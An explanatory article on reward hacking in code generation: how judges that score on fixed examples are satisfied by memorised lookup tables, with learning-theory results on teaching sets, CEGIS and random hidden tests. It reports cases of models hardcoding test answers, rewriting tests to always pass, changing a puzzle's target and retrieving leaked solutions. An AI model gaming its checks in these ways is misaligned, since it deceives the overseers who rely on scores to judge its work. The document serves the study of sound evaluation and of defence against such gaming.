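# Reward hacking by memorising visible examples: the limits of judges that score on examples

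## What an example-based judge is and how memorisation satisfies it

In AI research, reward hacking means that a model gets a high score without doing the task the score is meant to measure. One form arises when the score comes from a fixed list of examples, because a program that only stores the right answers to those examples gets the same score as one that does the task. The problem is most familiar from code, since developers usually check code by running it on a few inputs and comparing the outputs with the expected ones.

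A *judge* is any procedure that turns a model's output into a score or a reward. It may be a suite of unit tests (short scripts that run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results), a rule checker, or another model that reads the output. Many papers call this a "verifier". The *target* is the behaviour that the designer wants on all relevant inputs, but an example-based judge checks only a finite number of them. *Visible examples* are the inputs and expected outputs that the model can see, or can infer from repeated feedback. This feedback can be very limited. For example, if a model must answer yes or no on each of five known inputs and learns only whether all five answers are correct, it can find the answers in at most 2⁵ = 32 submissions. *Held-out examples*, or hidden tests, are used only for scoring, and the model never sees them or gets feedback from them.

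A *false positive* is an output that the judge accepts although it misses the target. A *false negative* is a correct output that the judge rejects. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) points out that when the judge's score feeds back into training, false positives reinforce wrong behaviour and false negatives penalise right behaviour.

That feedback is the basis of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a training method in which an automatic check determines the reward. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives unit tests and mathematics checkers as typical judges. The model writes several candidate outputs for a task, the judge scores each one, often with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and a parameter update makes the high-scoring candidates more likely in future. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues,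 2025) uses a simple version of this loop, which samples several programs for each problem, keeps only those the judge accepts, and trains the model to reproduce them. The update depends on the score and not on how the program achieved it, so a program that passes by storing a list of answers is reinforced as strongly as a correct one.

### A prime checker with five examples

Suppose the task is to write a function that takes a positive whole number and returns whether it is prime. The visible examples are 3, 4, 7, 9 and 11, and the expected answers are yes, no, yes, no and yes. Each program in the table below passes all five.

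| Program | How it works | Where it fails | Correct answers from 1 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | Stores the five answers; returns "not prime" for anything else | 2, 5, 13 and every other prime outside the list | 78 |
| "Odd and not 9" | Returns "prime" for every odd number except 9 | 1, 2, 15, 21, 25 and so on | 74 |
| Trial division | Looks for a divisor between 2 and the square root; returns "prime" if it finds none | 1, which has no divisor in that range and is not prime | 99 |

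Trial division is an honest attempt by someone who knew what a prime is but forgot a special case. The lookup table uses no concept of primality, and it gets 78 numbers right only because its default answer is "not prime" and most numbers up to 100 are not prime. If it returned an error message by default, it would get five right. "Odd and not 9" is harder to classify, because someone might sincerely guess that odd numbers are prime, see the test on 9 fail, and add an exception, while someone else might write the same line knowing it is wrong. Statisticians would call this rule overfitting, which means fitting the visible examples with a pattern that fails on other inputs. A lookup table is the extreme case of overfitting.

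The judge cannot distinguish the three. Let *f* be the target and *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ the visible inputs. The judge accepts a program *p* exactly when *p*(*x*ᵢ) = *f*(*x*ᵢ) for every *i* from 1 to *n*. Its verdict therefore depends only on those *n* values of *p*, and *p* may do anything on the remaining inputs. There is always a program that passes by storing the *n* pairs in a table, and each additional visible example only adds a line to that table. Such a judge can be *sound*, meaning free of false positives among the programs the model could produce, only if those programs are limited in some way.

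Wang and colleagues describe this more generally. A judge compresses a rich objective into a simple score, which creates equivalence classes, or sets of different behaviours that all receive the same reward. In the prime example, a correct program is in the same class as the three wrong ones, so training does not favour it over them. If a task is hard enough that most sincere attempts fail some visible test, training favours a lookup table, because it passes them all.

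Real models have produced programs very close to these. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) includes several from small open models after reinforcement learning. In a problem about sums of squares, the two visible tests used the lists [1, 2, 3] and [1, 4, 9], with expected answers 6 and 14. One model's program compared its input with those two lists, returned 6 or 14 on a match, and returned 0 otherwise. Another problem asked for the largest number smaller than *n* that divides *n*, and its visible tests used 3 and 7. Both are prime, so both answers are 1. The model submitted a function that always returned 1, with a comment explaining that it overrode the implementation to make the test pass.

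The same paper also describes programs with honest mistakes. One task was to rearrange and reduce the numbers in a list so that the smallest became 1 and neighbours differed by at most 1, then report the largest number possible. The program correctly sorted the list and capped the jumps, but it never set the first number to 1. All three visible lists already contained a 1, so the omission didn't affect the results on those tests. Another program mishandled overlapping time intervals, but none of the visible tests contained any.

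### Tampering and leaked solutions

In all these cases the judge runs as its designer intended. Two other failures also lead to an undeserved pass, and published counts often group them with memorisation.

Tampering with the judge is different from memorising its examples. Khalifa and colleagues' main task is an arithmetic puzzle: combine the numbers 6, 83, 96 and 10, each used once, to reach 57. The model receives one file for its solution and another with the test, and it can edit both. One of their models replaced the test with a function that always returns true. Another left the test alone and changed the target in the solution file from 57 to 175, which it could reach. The intact judge evaluates the submitted expression and compares the result with the target, so there is no list of answers to memorise. To pass without a solution, the model must therefore edit something it should have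 left alone, and comparing the files before and after will reveal the edit. That comparison would not catch a lookup table, because the table sits in the file where the solution belongs.

A model can also pass by finding the official solution somewhere in the environment, such as in a code repository's version history or on the internet. The submitted program may well be correct on every input, but passing no longer measures whether the model can solve the problem, and training then rewards searching for answers.

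Alibaba's Qwen Team, which builds the Qwen models, ran an automated review of one model's attempts at software repair tasks and counted these behaviours separately. The review flagged overfitting to visible tests in 30.00% of attempts, tampering with the evaluation harness in 8.25%, tampering with the tests' expected results in 3.69%, and retrieval of a solution in 4.32%. The team calls these "hacking-susceptible behaviors", so the figures are not rates of proven cheating. The judge passed 72.34% of attempts that retrieved a solution and 51.62% of those that overfitted to visible tests, compared with 59.99% of all attempts. The lower pass rate for overfitting may just reflect that models resort to it on tasks they find difficult.

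The boundaries are not sharp. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, treat tampering as a special case of reward hacking and call the line between tampering and other gaming "somewhat imprecise", because a reward function could in principle penalise every form of tampering. Some cases are mixed, such as a program that opens the test file while it runs and reads the answers from it. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, a benchmark for reward hacking in programming, class this with hardcoding, which seems right because the program looks up the answers instead of computing them. The distinction is good enough in practice, because the countermeasures differ. Write-protecting the tests stops the edits, and removing the repository's later history and the network connection closes off most leaks, but a model that can see the examples can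 still memorise them.

Taxonomies of reward hacking group behaviours differently. Wang and colleagues classify rewriting tests as exploitation of the environment, separate from shortcuts that satisfy an intact judge. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026), a collection of eleven reward-hacking datasets, groups hardcoded lookup, test modification and answer-key extraction as "evaluation gaming", and reserves "reward tampering" for changes to the code that computes the reward. A rate of evaluation gaming in this sense is therefore a poor measure of how often models memorise.

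### What counts as reward hacking

Before language models existed, statisticians knew that a curve with enough free parameters can pass through every data point and still predict new points badly. Software engineers knew that a program can pass every test and still be wrong, because tests cover a limited set of cases. Skalse and colleagues gave the first formal definition of reward hacking in 2022.

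They consider two reward functions, a proxy that training uses and a true reward that expresses what the designer wants, over a set of policies. A policy is a way of behaving; in the prime example it is a program. The two rewards are *hackable* if the set contains policies π and π′ for which

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′),

where J is the expected total reward. Take the pass rate on the five visible examples as the proxy and the share of correct answers from 1 to 100 as the true reward. A program that errs only on 9 scores 4/5 on the proxy and 99/100 on the true reward. The lookup table scores 5/5 and 78/100. Replacing the nearly correct program with the table raises the proxy and lowers the true reward, so the pair is hackable. The definition requires a strict reversal of this kind. A tie is not enough, and the three wrong programs in the table above tie with a correct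 one at 5/5.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) later proposed defining reward hacking relative to a base policy. Optimising a proxy counts as reward hacking if the resulting policy earns less true reward than the base policy, which in the paper's traffic example is typical human driving. By this definition, a lookup table counts as reward hacking only if the base policy, such as the model before training, would have earned more true reward.

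Neither definition refers to intent or settles what to call a single program that passes the visible tests and fails hidden ones, and authors disagree about this. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) take the broadest view in *SpecBench*. The *visible-hidden gap* is the pass rate on visible examples minus the pass rate on held-out examples, and they call it the "reward hacking gap". Their hidden tests check only what the specification requires, so in their view a program that meets the specification passes both suites and any positive gap shows gaming. Yet when they inspected the programs, they found that deliberate exploits were rare (one was a C compiler that had memorised its tests), and they describe the most common failure as not deliberate. Quan and colleagues likewise count as reward hacking any behaviour that satisfies the evaluation without fulfilling the task.

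For ordinary coding problems, Khalifa and colleagues write that a visible pass with a hidden failure "is not, by itself, evidence of reward hacking", because ordinary bugs produce the same result. They use a second model to read each program, and they count the program as a hack only if it copies values from the visible tests or returns hardcoded answers that would not generalise. Gabor and colleagues add a middle category for "heuristic solutions", which have some structure and work on many cases. They consider these misaligned but "not blatant reward hacking". "Odd and not 9" would probably belong in this category. The reported rate can change tenfold depending on which category is counted. On 145 well-posed problems, Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4 hardcoded test cases in 2.1% of attempts and wrote heuristic solutions in 20.7%.

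*Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) defines reward hacking by the model's actions. Any edit to the test files counts, even if the submitted program is correct, but merely reading the tests does not. An advantage of this definition is that it matches the instructions given to the model, which forbid actions rather than outcomes. It also means that the reported rates include some correct programs.

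The prime checker shows why the narrower view is better supported for single programs. Suppose the held-out examples are 1 and 15. The lookup table answers "not prime" to both and has no gap, while trial division fails on 1 and has a gap of 50 percentage points. If the held-out examples are 2 and 13 instead, the table fails both and trial division passes both. The gap measures how badly a program generalises to the particular inputs held out, and telling a stored answer from a forgotten special case requires reading the code. The gap is still useful as a measure over many programs, because it is easy to measure and doesn't require judging motives. But a rate of reward hacking is hard to interpret without knowing how reward hacking was defined. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in evaluation, advises against pooling different mechanisms into one rate. It recommends that studies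 report whether the model could inspect the tests, what rule defined an exploit, and whether the behaviour persisted after the loophole was closed.

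## Theory: when known examples are enough to certify a program

Learning theory and program synthesis (the automatic construction of programs from a description of what they should do) both study how narrow a model's range of programs must be for an example-based judge to be sound. If the model must write in a narrow enough language, a short list of examples certifies a program even when the model can see the whole list. Certifying a program in an ordinary programming language requires examples covering every possible input.

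### Teaching sets

Let *f* again be the target, *S* the set of visible inputs, and *C* the class of functions that the model's possible programs compute. Two programs that give the same output on every input count as one function. The judge is sound for *f* relative to *C* if it accepts no other function in *C*:

if *p* is in *C* and *p*(*x*) = *f*(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, then *p* = *f*.

*A Labelled Sample Compression Scheme* (Mansouri and Zilles, 2022) calls a set of examples a *teaching set* for a function if that function is the only one in the class that fits them. If *C* contains *f*, the judge is therefore sound exactly when its examples form a teaching set for *f* in *C*. This condition is the same whether or not the model can see the examples.

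If the task is so hard that *C* does not contain *f*, a sound judge must reject every function in *C*, so the examples must rule them all out. *Classifying the Arithmetical Complexity of Teaching Models* (2016) describes a related measure, the extended teaching dimension, which covers targets both inside and outside the class.

Suppose the model can produce only four prime checkers: a correct one and the three wrong ones from the previous section. The visible inputs 3, 4, 7, 9 and 11 are not a teaching set, since all four programs pass on them. The inputs 1 and 2 are a teaching set, because trial division and "odd and not 9" both call 1 prime, and the lookup table calls 2 not prime. No single input is enough, because trial division fails only on 1, which the lookup table gets right. Passing on 1 and 2 certifies a program only within this class of four, since a lookup table that also stored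 the answers for 1 and 2 would pass too.

In the early 1990s Sally Goldman and Michael Kearns turned the idea into a measure of a whole class. The *teaching dimension* of *C* is the number of examples needed for the hardest function in it, if a helpful teacher picks the examples:

TD(*C*) = max over *f* in *C* of the size of the smallest teaching set for *f*.

*A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (Jha and Seshia, 2015) applies the teaching dimension to program synthesis. Jha and Seshia note that the teaching dimension of a finite class *C* is at most |*C*| − 1. One example per wrong function is enough, because each wrong function differs from the target on at least one input. Goldman and Kearns found a class that needs exactly that many. Finding the smallest set of examples is hard in general. In the prime example, inputs 1 and 2 each eliminate two of the three rivals, and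 the task is to eliminate all three with as few inputs as possible. This is the set-cover problem, which is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently. Jha and Seshia use set cover to prove their own hardness result for synthesis.

### A single exception

Most programming languages let a programmer make an exception for one input. That is enough to defeat any incomplete list of examples.

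Suppose that for every input *z*, the class *C* contains a function that differs from *f* at *z* and agrees with it everywhere else. If *z* is outside *S*, this function gives the right answer on all of *S*, so the judge accepts it even though it is not *f*. The judge is therefore sound only if *S* contains every input, which is impossible for a finite list when there are infinitely many inputs.

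Mansouri and Zilles describe a class of thirteen functions on five inputs. One function answers 0 everywhere, and five others each answer 1 on a different single input. Certifying the all-zero function takes all five inputs, because if one is left out, the function that answers 1 only there also fits the examples. Another function in the class needs only one example, because it is the only one that answers 1 on the fifth input. The number of examples needed thus depends on the target and the other functions in the class, so the number of tests alone does not establish soundness.

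The number of functions that fit the known examples can be enormous. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ten-bit inputs, and a yes/no function assigns one of two answers to each, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ such functions. Twenty examples fix twenty of the answers and leave 1,004 free, so 2¹⁰⁰⁴ functions (about 10³⁰²) still fit, and only one of them is the target. Each further example halves the number, but two functions remain even after 1,023 examples.

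The argument applies even if a model can't write all of those functions, because adding one line to a correct program is enough. For example, adding "if the input is 613, return not prime" to a correct prime checker makes it wrong, since 613 is prime, but it still passes every test suite that omits 613.

For honest mistakes, a class of everything the model *could* produce is arguably too pessimistic, since hardly any programmer or model would write that line. Bugs tend to affect many inputs at once, and a modest test suite catches most bugs of that kind. This argument is weaker for a model in training, because training also reinforces odd programs that pass, such as the hardcoded ones in *Countdown-Code*. Soundness is a worst-case property, and a judge without it may still work well as long as nothing pushes the model towards the wrong programs it accepts.

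A cap on program length makes the class finite, so a finite teaching set exists, but the set may be far too large to use. If the correct program leaves room under the cap for one comparison with a whole number of up to six digits, *S* must contain all million inputs from 0 to 999,999. Jha and Seshia list the teaching dimension of simple loop programs with linear integer arithmetic as an open problem. If those programs may make an exception for any constant, the argument above settles the problem by showing that no finite number of examples is enough. The interesting versions of the problem limit program length or the constants.

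#### Learnable but not certifiable

A class of functions can be easy to learn approximately but impossible to certify. The standard measure of how hard a class is to learn approximately from random examples is its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of inputs on which its functions can produce every combination of yes and no. *The Complexity of Learning Acyclic Conditional Preference Networks* (2018) explains that the number of random examples a learner needs grows linearly with the VC dimension.

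The same work considers the class containing the function that always answers no and every function that answers yes on exactly one input. No function in the class answers yes on two inputs, so its VC dimension is 1, the lowest value for a class with more than one function. But the teaching set for the always-no function must contain every input. *Teaching and compressing for low VC-dimension* (2015) gives a more extreme example, an infinite class of VC dimension 1 in which no function has a finite teaching set. No finite list of examples can give an exact guarantee for such classes, though random hidden examples can give an approximate one.

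Some theories of teaching need fewer examples because they assume that the learner cooperates. In *recursive teaching*, teacher and learner agree on an order of functions. They first set aside the functions that are easiest to teach, which here are those with a single yes. Only the always-no function is then left, so it needs no examples, but the learner has to choose the always-no function whenever the examples allow it. A judge cannot rely on such an agreement, because it gives the same reward to every program that passes. The plain teaching set requires no assumption about the learner, so it is the right condition for soundness.

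### A language of polynomials

The exception argument fails in languages that cannot express exceptions. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) uses a toy language of this kind, with six instructions: add 1, subtract 1, double, triple, negate and square. A program applies its instructions in order to an integer *x*, and every target program has four instructions. For example, "square, add 1, triple, negate" computes −3(*x*² + 1).

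Every such program computes a polynomial. Squaring doubles the degree of the current expression, and the other instructions leave the degree unchanged. The program starts with *x*, which has degree 1, so after four steps the degree is at most 2⁴ = 16.

Let *p* and *q* be two four-step programs that compute different functions. Their difference *p* − *q* is a nonzero polynomial of degree at most 16, so it has at most 16 roots, and the two programs agree on at most 16 inputs. A program that matches the target on 17 distinct inputs must therefore compute the same function as the target, so any 17 distinct inputs form a teaching set for every program in the language.

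The judge can show the model all 17 inputs and their answers in advance. The model still can't pass by memorising them, because four arithmetic steps cannot store a table of 17 arbitrary answers. It can pass only by writing a program that computes the target on every integer. The judge therefore doesn't need to keep the inputs secret or choose them at random.

The guarantee disappears if the language also includes the instruction "if *x* equals *k*, return *c*". Adding this instruction to the correct program, with *k* = 100 and a wrong value for *c*, produces a wrong program that still passes every list of examples that omits 100. A model could also pass all 17 examples by writing a lookup table, with one such instruction per example.

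#### Are eight points enough?

Reddy M and Karmakar use fewer than 17 points. They score each candidate program by the share of eight input-output pairs it matches, and call this check the sound verifier. They also use this score as the ground truth, so the check agrees with the ground truth by definition, whatever the eight inputs are. The perfect soundness they report is therefore no evidence that a program matching all eight pairs computes the target.

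Eight points are enough if the candidates also have four steps and the inputs are eight different integers. The degree argument gives a sufficient number of points, but not the smallest. Comparing the possible polynomials shows that two different four-step programs never agree on more than seven integers. Two different polynomials of degree 4 or less agree on at most four. The program that squares four times computes *x*¹⁶, which grows so fast that it can match another program only at the seven integers from −3 to 3. The remaining pairs involve a polynomial of degree 8, and they also agree on at most seven integers. Four points can be too few. The programs for (*x*² − 1)² and 3(*x*² − 1) both return 0 at 1 and −1 and 9 at 2 and −2, but at 0 the first returns 1 and the second returns −3.

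However, the candidates in the experiment may well be longer than the targets. Reddy M and Karmakar put the number of candidate programs at about 4.6 × 10⁴, which is close to 6⁶ = 46,656, the number of six-step programs. Six steps allow a degree of up to 64, so the degree argument requires 65 points. Eight points might still be enough, but showing this would require comparing the six-step programs with the targets.

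This only slightly affects what the experiment shows, because its main purpose is to compare how well two judges find programs that fit the eight points. One is the eight-point check, and the other is a learned judge that looks at the instructions without running the program. When each judge picked the best of 2,048 candidates, the check's choices matched 83.1% of the eight points on average and the learned judge's matched 10.4%.

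In a later experiment, Reddy M and Karmakar also apply the label to the unit tests of MBPP, a collection of 974 short Python problems, where it is harder to defend. A Python program can treat any single input as a special case, so those tests cannot be sound relative to all Python programs. They may be reliable for the programs a particular model tends to write, but that has to be measured.

### One more operator

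Additions that look less suspicious than conditional instructions can also break a guarantee. In *Characterizing LTL Formulas by Examples*, ten Cate, Fisman and Ohayon (2026) studied teaching sets for formulas of linear temporal logic (LTL), which engineers use to state how a system should behave over time. Each example is a sequence of steps, labelled by whether it satisfies the formula.

Take the formula "*p* holds now and at the next step", and suppose that the language has only "and" and "next" to combine basic statements. Three examples certify the formula:

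- *p* holds at both steps, and the formula is true.
- *p* holds only at the second step, and the formula is false.
- *p* holds only at the first step, and the formula is false.

If the language also has "or", the same three examples no longer single out the target. The language can now express a rival formula, "*p* holds now and at the next step, or *q* holds now", which fits all three examples because *q* never occurs in them.

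Other formulas, such as "*p* holds at some point", have no finite teaching set even in fairly modest languages. The rivals of this formula include "*p* holds within *n* steps" for every *n*. Any finite list of finite sequences has a longest one, so a rival with *n* larger than that length fits the whole list. In the same way, a program that works on all inputs up to a certain size but fails on larger ones can pass a test suite.

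ten Cate and colleagues classified the fragments of the logic by the operators they allow. For finite sequences, they found that a finite teaching set is "the exception rather than the rule". Six maximal fragments guarantee one for every formula, and all six can express rather little. They also note that a positive result carries over to any smaller language and a negative result to any larger one. This makes the negative results the more useful ones for judges of real code, since ordinary programming languages contain so many small languages.

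They partly solve this problem by changing what counts as an example. A *schematic example* is a pattern that stands for infinitely many sequences, such as "any number of empty steps, then *p*". The target "*p* holds at some point" is true for every sequence in the pattern, while each rival with a fixed limit *n* is false for some of them. A judge that uses the pattern has to reason about all the sequences at once instead of running the formula on a few of them.

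### Counterexample-guided synthesis

Program synthesis has a standard way to avoid relying on a fixed list of examples. *Counterexample-guided inductive synthesis* (CEGIS) has two parts, a learner and an oracle. The oracle has access to a specification, a formal statement of which outputs are correct for each input. The process runs in rounds:

1. The learner proposes a program that fits all the examples so far. At the start there may be none.
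2. The oracle checks the program against the specification.
3. If the program is correct on every input, the process ends.
4. Otherwise the oracle returns a counterexample, an input on which the program fails, and the learner adds it to its examples and tries again.

Suppose the learner must recognise the primes from 1 to 100 and builds only lookup tables that answer "not prime" by default. The first table is empty, so the oracle returns a prime as a counterexample. The learner stores it, and the oracle returns another. There are 25 primes up to 100, so after 25 counterexamples the table is correct and the oracle accepts it. If the task covers all positive integers, the process never ends, because every finite table misses a prime. Memorising counterexamples wastes time, but it cannot get a wrong program accepted.

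The oracle can offer this protection only because its specification covers every input, so its confirmation of a program means that no counterexample exists. A test suite can return only its own tests as counterexamples, and a program that passes them all may still fail on other inputs. Generating random tests adds more cases, but failure to find a counterexample still does not prove that none exists. Wilf and colleagues use a formal verifier as the judge in training because its acceptance covers all inputs that the specification permits.

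The drawback is that someone must write a specification that expresses the target. If the specification requires only that a program's output be in sorted order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification may leave some choices open, as Jha and Seshia's framework allows, so that several programs count as correct, but it must include every requirement that matters to the designer.

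The oracle's confirmation can also greatly reduce the number of examples needed. Jha and Seshia state a theorem that the number of counterexamples a synthesiser needs, for the hardest target in a class, is at least the teaching dimension. Their proof treats the examples as the learner's only source of information, which is not quite right when the oracle also confirms correct programs. In the earlier example of the always-no function and the functions with a single yes, the teaching dimension is 1,024 if there are 1,024 inputs. But a learner that first proposes the always-no function needs at most one counterexample, because the oracle either confirms the proposal or returns the one input where the answer is yes. The theorem holds if the examples alone must identify the target, as they must when a judge has a fixed test suite.

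### More expressive languages and more overfitting

A synthesiser still has to choose which language to search. *Overfitting in Synthesis* (Padhi, Millstein and colleagues, 2019) studied this choice for tools that combine CEGIS with a *grammar*, a set of rules for the programs the tool may write. A richer grammar can express more solutions, but it also allows more wrong programs that fit the current examples.

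The definition of learnability is deliberately generous. A problem is *m-learnable* by a given learner if, with some oracle, the learner finds a correct program after at most *m* counterexamples. One helpful sequence of counterexamples is enough, so the learner doesn't have to succeed with typical or random ones.

Even so, no learner succeeds on everything. Let *X* be a finite set of inputs and *Y* a finite set of outputs. Padhi and colleagues prove a *no-free-lunch theorem*: if the grammar can express more than

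Σ |*X*|! · |*Y*|^*i* / (|*X*| − *i*)!, summed over *i* from 0 to *m*,

different functions, then for every learner there is a solvable problem that is not *m*-learnable by it. A different learner can solve that same problem with *m* counterexamples or fewer.

The proof is a counting argument. The sum is the number of possible sequences of at most *m* counterexamples. In each term, |*X*|!/(|*X*| − *i*)! is the number of ways to choose *i* inputs in order, and |*Y*|^*i* is the number of possible outputs for them. The learner is deterministic, so it proposes at most one program after each sequence. If the grammar expresses more functions than there are sequences, there is at least one function the learner never proposes, and it fails on a specification that only that function satisfies. A different learner that proposes this function first solves the problem at once, so the difficulty depends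 on how well the learner suits the problem.

For the yes/no functions on ten bits, the formula gives *m* = 93. Every learner needs at least 94 counterexamples for some function, even if the oracle chooses the most helpful ones. A judge with a fixed list of examples needs all 1,024 inputs for the same class, because it has no oracle to confirm that a guess is correct.

Padhi and colleagues also extend the theorem to infinitely many inputs, but that version has little bearing on real programs. It requires a grammar that expresses uncountably many functions, more than there are whole numbers. Any programming language can express only countably many, because each program is a finite string of symbols. The single-exception argument doesn't require uncountably many functions and works for any language with a conditional.

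Their measure of overfitting is more relevant to a judge because it counts false positives. For a problem and a set *Z* of examples, the *potential for overfitting*, written Ω, is the number of programs in the grammar that fit *Z* but violate the specification. A judge that checks only *Z* would wrongly accept these programs, so it is sound if Ω is zero. In the polynomial language with 17 points, Ω is zero. Adding "if *x* equals *k*, return *c*" to the language makes Ω infinite.

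On finite sets, if the grammar expresses more functions than there are possible sets of *m* examples, then some solvable problem has Ω above zero for every choice of *m* examples. Enlarging a grammar also never lowers Ω on the same problem and examples, because any wrong program that fits the examples is still available in the larger grammar. Extending the language can therefore make a sound test suite unsound, but not the reverse.

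#### The experiment with six grammars

Padhi and colleagues tested five synthesis tools on 180 problems, each with six increasingly expressive grammars and a 30-minute limit. Each problem asked for a *loop invariant*, a condition that is true before a loop starts and after every pass, and that is strong enough to prove the program correct.

Richer grammars caused every tool to fail on more problems that it could solve with simpler grammars. For example, when the grammar gained multiplication by a constant, the tool CVC4 failed on 21 problems it had solved with simpler grammars. This alone does not show overfitting, because a richer grammar also gives the tool more programs to search.

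To separate the two causes, the researchers counted the rounds that one tool, LoopInvGen, needed. They compared pairs of successful runs on the same problem with different grammars. In 65% of the pairs, the richer grammar made the tool perform worse. Among these slower runs, 67% took the same number of rounds, which points to the larger search space, and 27% took more rounds, which points to wrong candidates that the oracle had to reject. Overfitting therefore slowed this tool, but it was not the main cause.

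The effect was especially clear in one problem. Its program starts *x* at 0 and *y* at a fixed number *m*, then counts *x* up to *n*, increasing *y* whenever *x* exceeds *m*. The tool had to prove that *y* equals *n* at the end.

| Grammar | What it adds | Rounds | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equalities | Tests of equality | No solution | – |
| Intervals | Comparisons such as "less than" | 19 | 0.32 s |
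| Octagons | Addition and subtraction | 57 | 2.49 s |
| Polyhedra | Multiplication by a constant | 57 | 2.48 s |
| Polynomials | Multiplication of variables | 76 | 55.3 s |
| Peano | Arbitrary integer arithmetic | 88 | 68.0 s |

The tool found exactly the same invariant with the Polyhedra and Peano grammars, but it took 31 more rounds with Peano. Along the way it proposed conditions such as "*y* equals 1, or *y* equals 0, or *m* is less than 1, or *x*²*y* is greater than 1", combined with a further clause. These conditions fitted the examples it had at the time but had little to do with how the loop works.

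Searching smaller grammars alongside the largest one reduced the problem. Padhi and colleagues first ran several copies of a tool in parallel, each with a different grammar, and then built a version of LoopInvGen that interleaves the grammars in a single search. On problems from a 2018 synthesis competition, the new version solved 117 in 429 seconds, and the original solved 115 in 2,191 seconds. With either method, failures tended to decrease as the largest grammar became more expressive, so the tools could benefit from the added expressiveness without all the drawbacks.

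In all of these runs the oracle checked each candidate, so a wrong one only led to another round. Without such an oracle, the same candidate would have been the final answer. Padhi and colleagues point out that their notion of overfitting doesn't apply to *programming by example*, where the examples are the entire specification and every program that fits them counts as correct. By that standard, a lookup table is a valid solution, and it becomes a failure only because the designer wanted something the examples didn't express. The choice of language still matters in that setting. Padhi and colleagues cite Jeevana Inala and Rishabh Singh, who found that searching simpler grammars first greatly reduced the number of examples needed to find programs that worked on unseen data. Searching in this order makes a program more likely to generalise but doesn't guarantee it, because every false positive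 is still in the language.

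## Theory: what hidden random tests guarantee, and how selection and reuse weaken it

Ordinary programming languages can express a lookup table for any list of examples, so passing known examples rarely proves that a program is correct. Hidden tests drawn at random give a weaker guarantee, which holds in every language, that a program that is often wrong will probably fail at least one of them. The guarantee is strongest for a single program written before the tests run. It weakens when a model submits many programs, and further when the model learns from the results.

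### One fixed program

Suppose a program is wrong on a share ε of inputs, and the judge draws *m* hidden inputs independently from the same distribution. The program gets each input right with probability 1 − ε, so it passes all of them with probability

(1 − ε)^*m*.

| Share of inputs the program gets wrong | Passes 3 tests | Passes 20 tests | Passes 100 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22% | 47% | 0.7% | below 0.1% |
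| 5% | 86% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 97% | 82% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 99.7% | 98% | 90% |

Since (1 − ε)^*m* is at most e^(−ε*m*), the chance of passing is at most δ when *m* ≥ ln(1/δ)/ε. For ε = 5% and δ = 1%, this bound is about 92 tests.

This table also applies to the prime checkers from the first section. The memorised lookup table is wrong on 22 of the numbers from 1 to 100, so it has a 0.7% chance of passing 20 hidden tests. Trial division is nearly correct, failing only on the number 1, so its chance is 82%.

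However, ε is an average over the distribution the tests are drawn from. Fewer than 8% of the numbers up to one million are prime, so on that range the same lookup table is wrong less than 8% of the time and passes all 20 tests about one time in five. If the designer draws half of the tests from the primes, its chance of passing falls to about one in a million.

The formula also guarantees very little about rare inputs. The prime checker with an exception for 613, from the previous section, is wrong on one input in a million. It passes 100 random tests with probability 99.99%, and a 99% chance of catching it requires about 4.6 million random tests, more than four times the number of inputs. A low average error gives little protection if an attacker can choose 613 as the input.

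### Choosing among many candidates

The calculation assumes that nobody used the tests to choose the program. Suppose instead that a model writes a million programs, each wrong on 5% of inputs, and submits any that passes 100 hidden tests. Each program has a 0.59% chance of passing, so about 5,900 will pass.

A *union bound* gives the number of tests needed to prevent this. Let there be *N* candidate programs, chosen without knowledge of the tests. Any candidate that is wrong on more than a share ε of inputs passes with probability at most e^(−ε*m*). The probability that at least one such candidate passes is no larger than the sum of the separate probabilities, which is at most *N*e^(−ε*m*). Setting this to δ and solving for *m* gives

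*m* ≥ (ln *N* + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

For a million candidates, ε = 5% and δ = 1%, about 370 tests are enough. That is only four times as many as for a single program, because the number of tests grows with the logarithm of *N*.

The *N* candidates can be all the programs the model could write, not just those it did write. The bound then holds even if the model sees the tests, provided that the designer drew them at random. With probability 1 − δ, no bad program in the class passes all the tests, so it doesn't matter how the model searches. But the bound ignores the structure of the class, so it can require more tests than necessary. The polynomial language in the previous section has at most 6⁴ = 1,296 different programs, and the formula gives 236 random tests to keep the error below 5%, although tests on any 17 distinct inputs are enough to show that a program is exactly correct.

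#### Program length and the Occam bound

The number of possible programs depends on how long they may be. There are fewer than 2^(*b*+1) programs of at most *b* bits, and substituting this for *N* gives the *Occam bound*:

*m* ≥ ((*b* + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

At ε = 5%, each additional bit of program length requires about 14 more tests. A short program that fits many random examples probably captures a real pattern, because there are too few short programs for one to fit by luck.

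The bound guarantees nothing once a program may be as long as the list of answers. Storing *m* yes/no answers takes *m* bits. With *b* = *m*, the right-hand side is more than *m* ln 2/ε, which exceeds *m* for every ε below 69%, so no number of tests satisfies the inequality. This is expected, because the class now contains a lookup table. A guarantee at ε = 5% requires a program shorter than about 7% of the answer list. A thousand yes/no tests cover programs of up to 64 bits, or eight characters of text. A looser length limit may still help in practice, but this bound doesn't show that it will.

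When tests stay hidden, it is better to count the programs submitted, because the model cannot store answers it has never seen. A million submissions then need 370 tests, regardless of how long the programs are. This assumes the judge reveals nothing that helps the model write its next program.

### The ceiling on resampling

Many systems use a judge to filter outputs: the model writes one program after another until one passes. Let *p* now be the probability that a program is correct, and *f* the probability that a wrong program passes. Assume for simplicity that every correct program passes. Each attempt then has three possible outcomes:

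- It is correct and passes, with probability *p*.
- It is wrong and passes, with probability (1 − *p*)*f*.
- It fails, and the model tries again.

Failed attempts only delay the result. The share of accepted programs that are correct is

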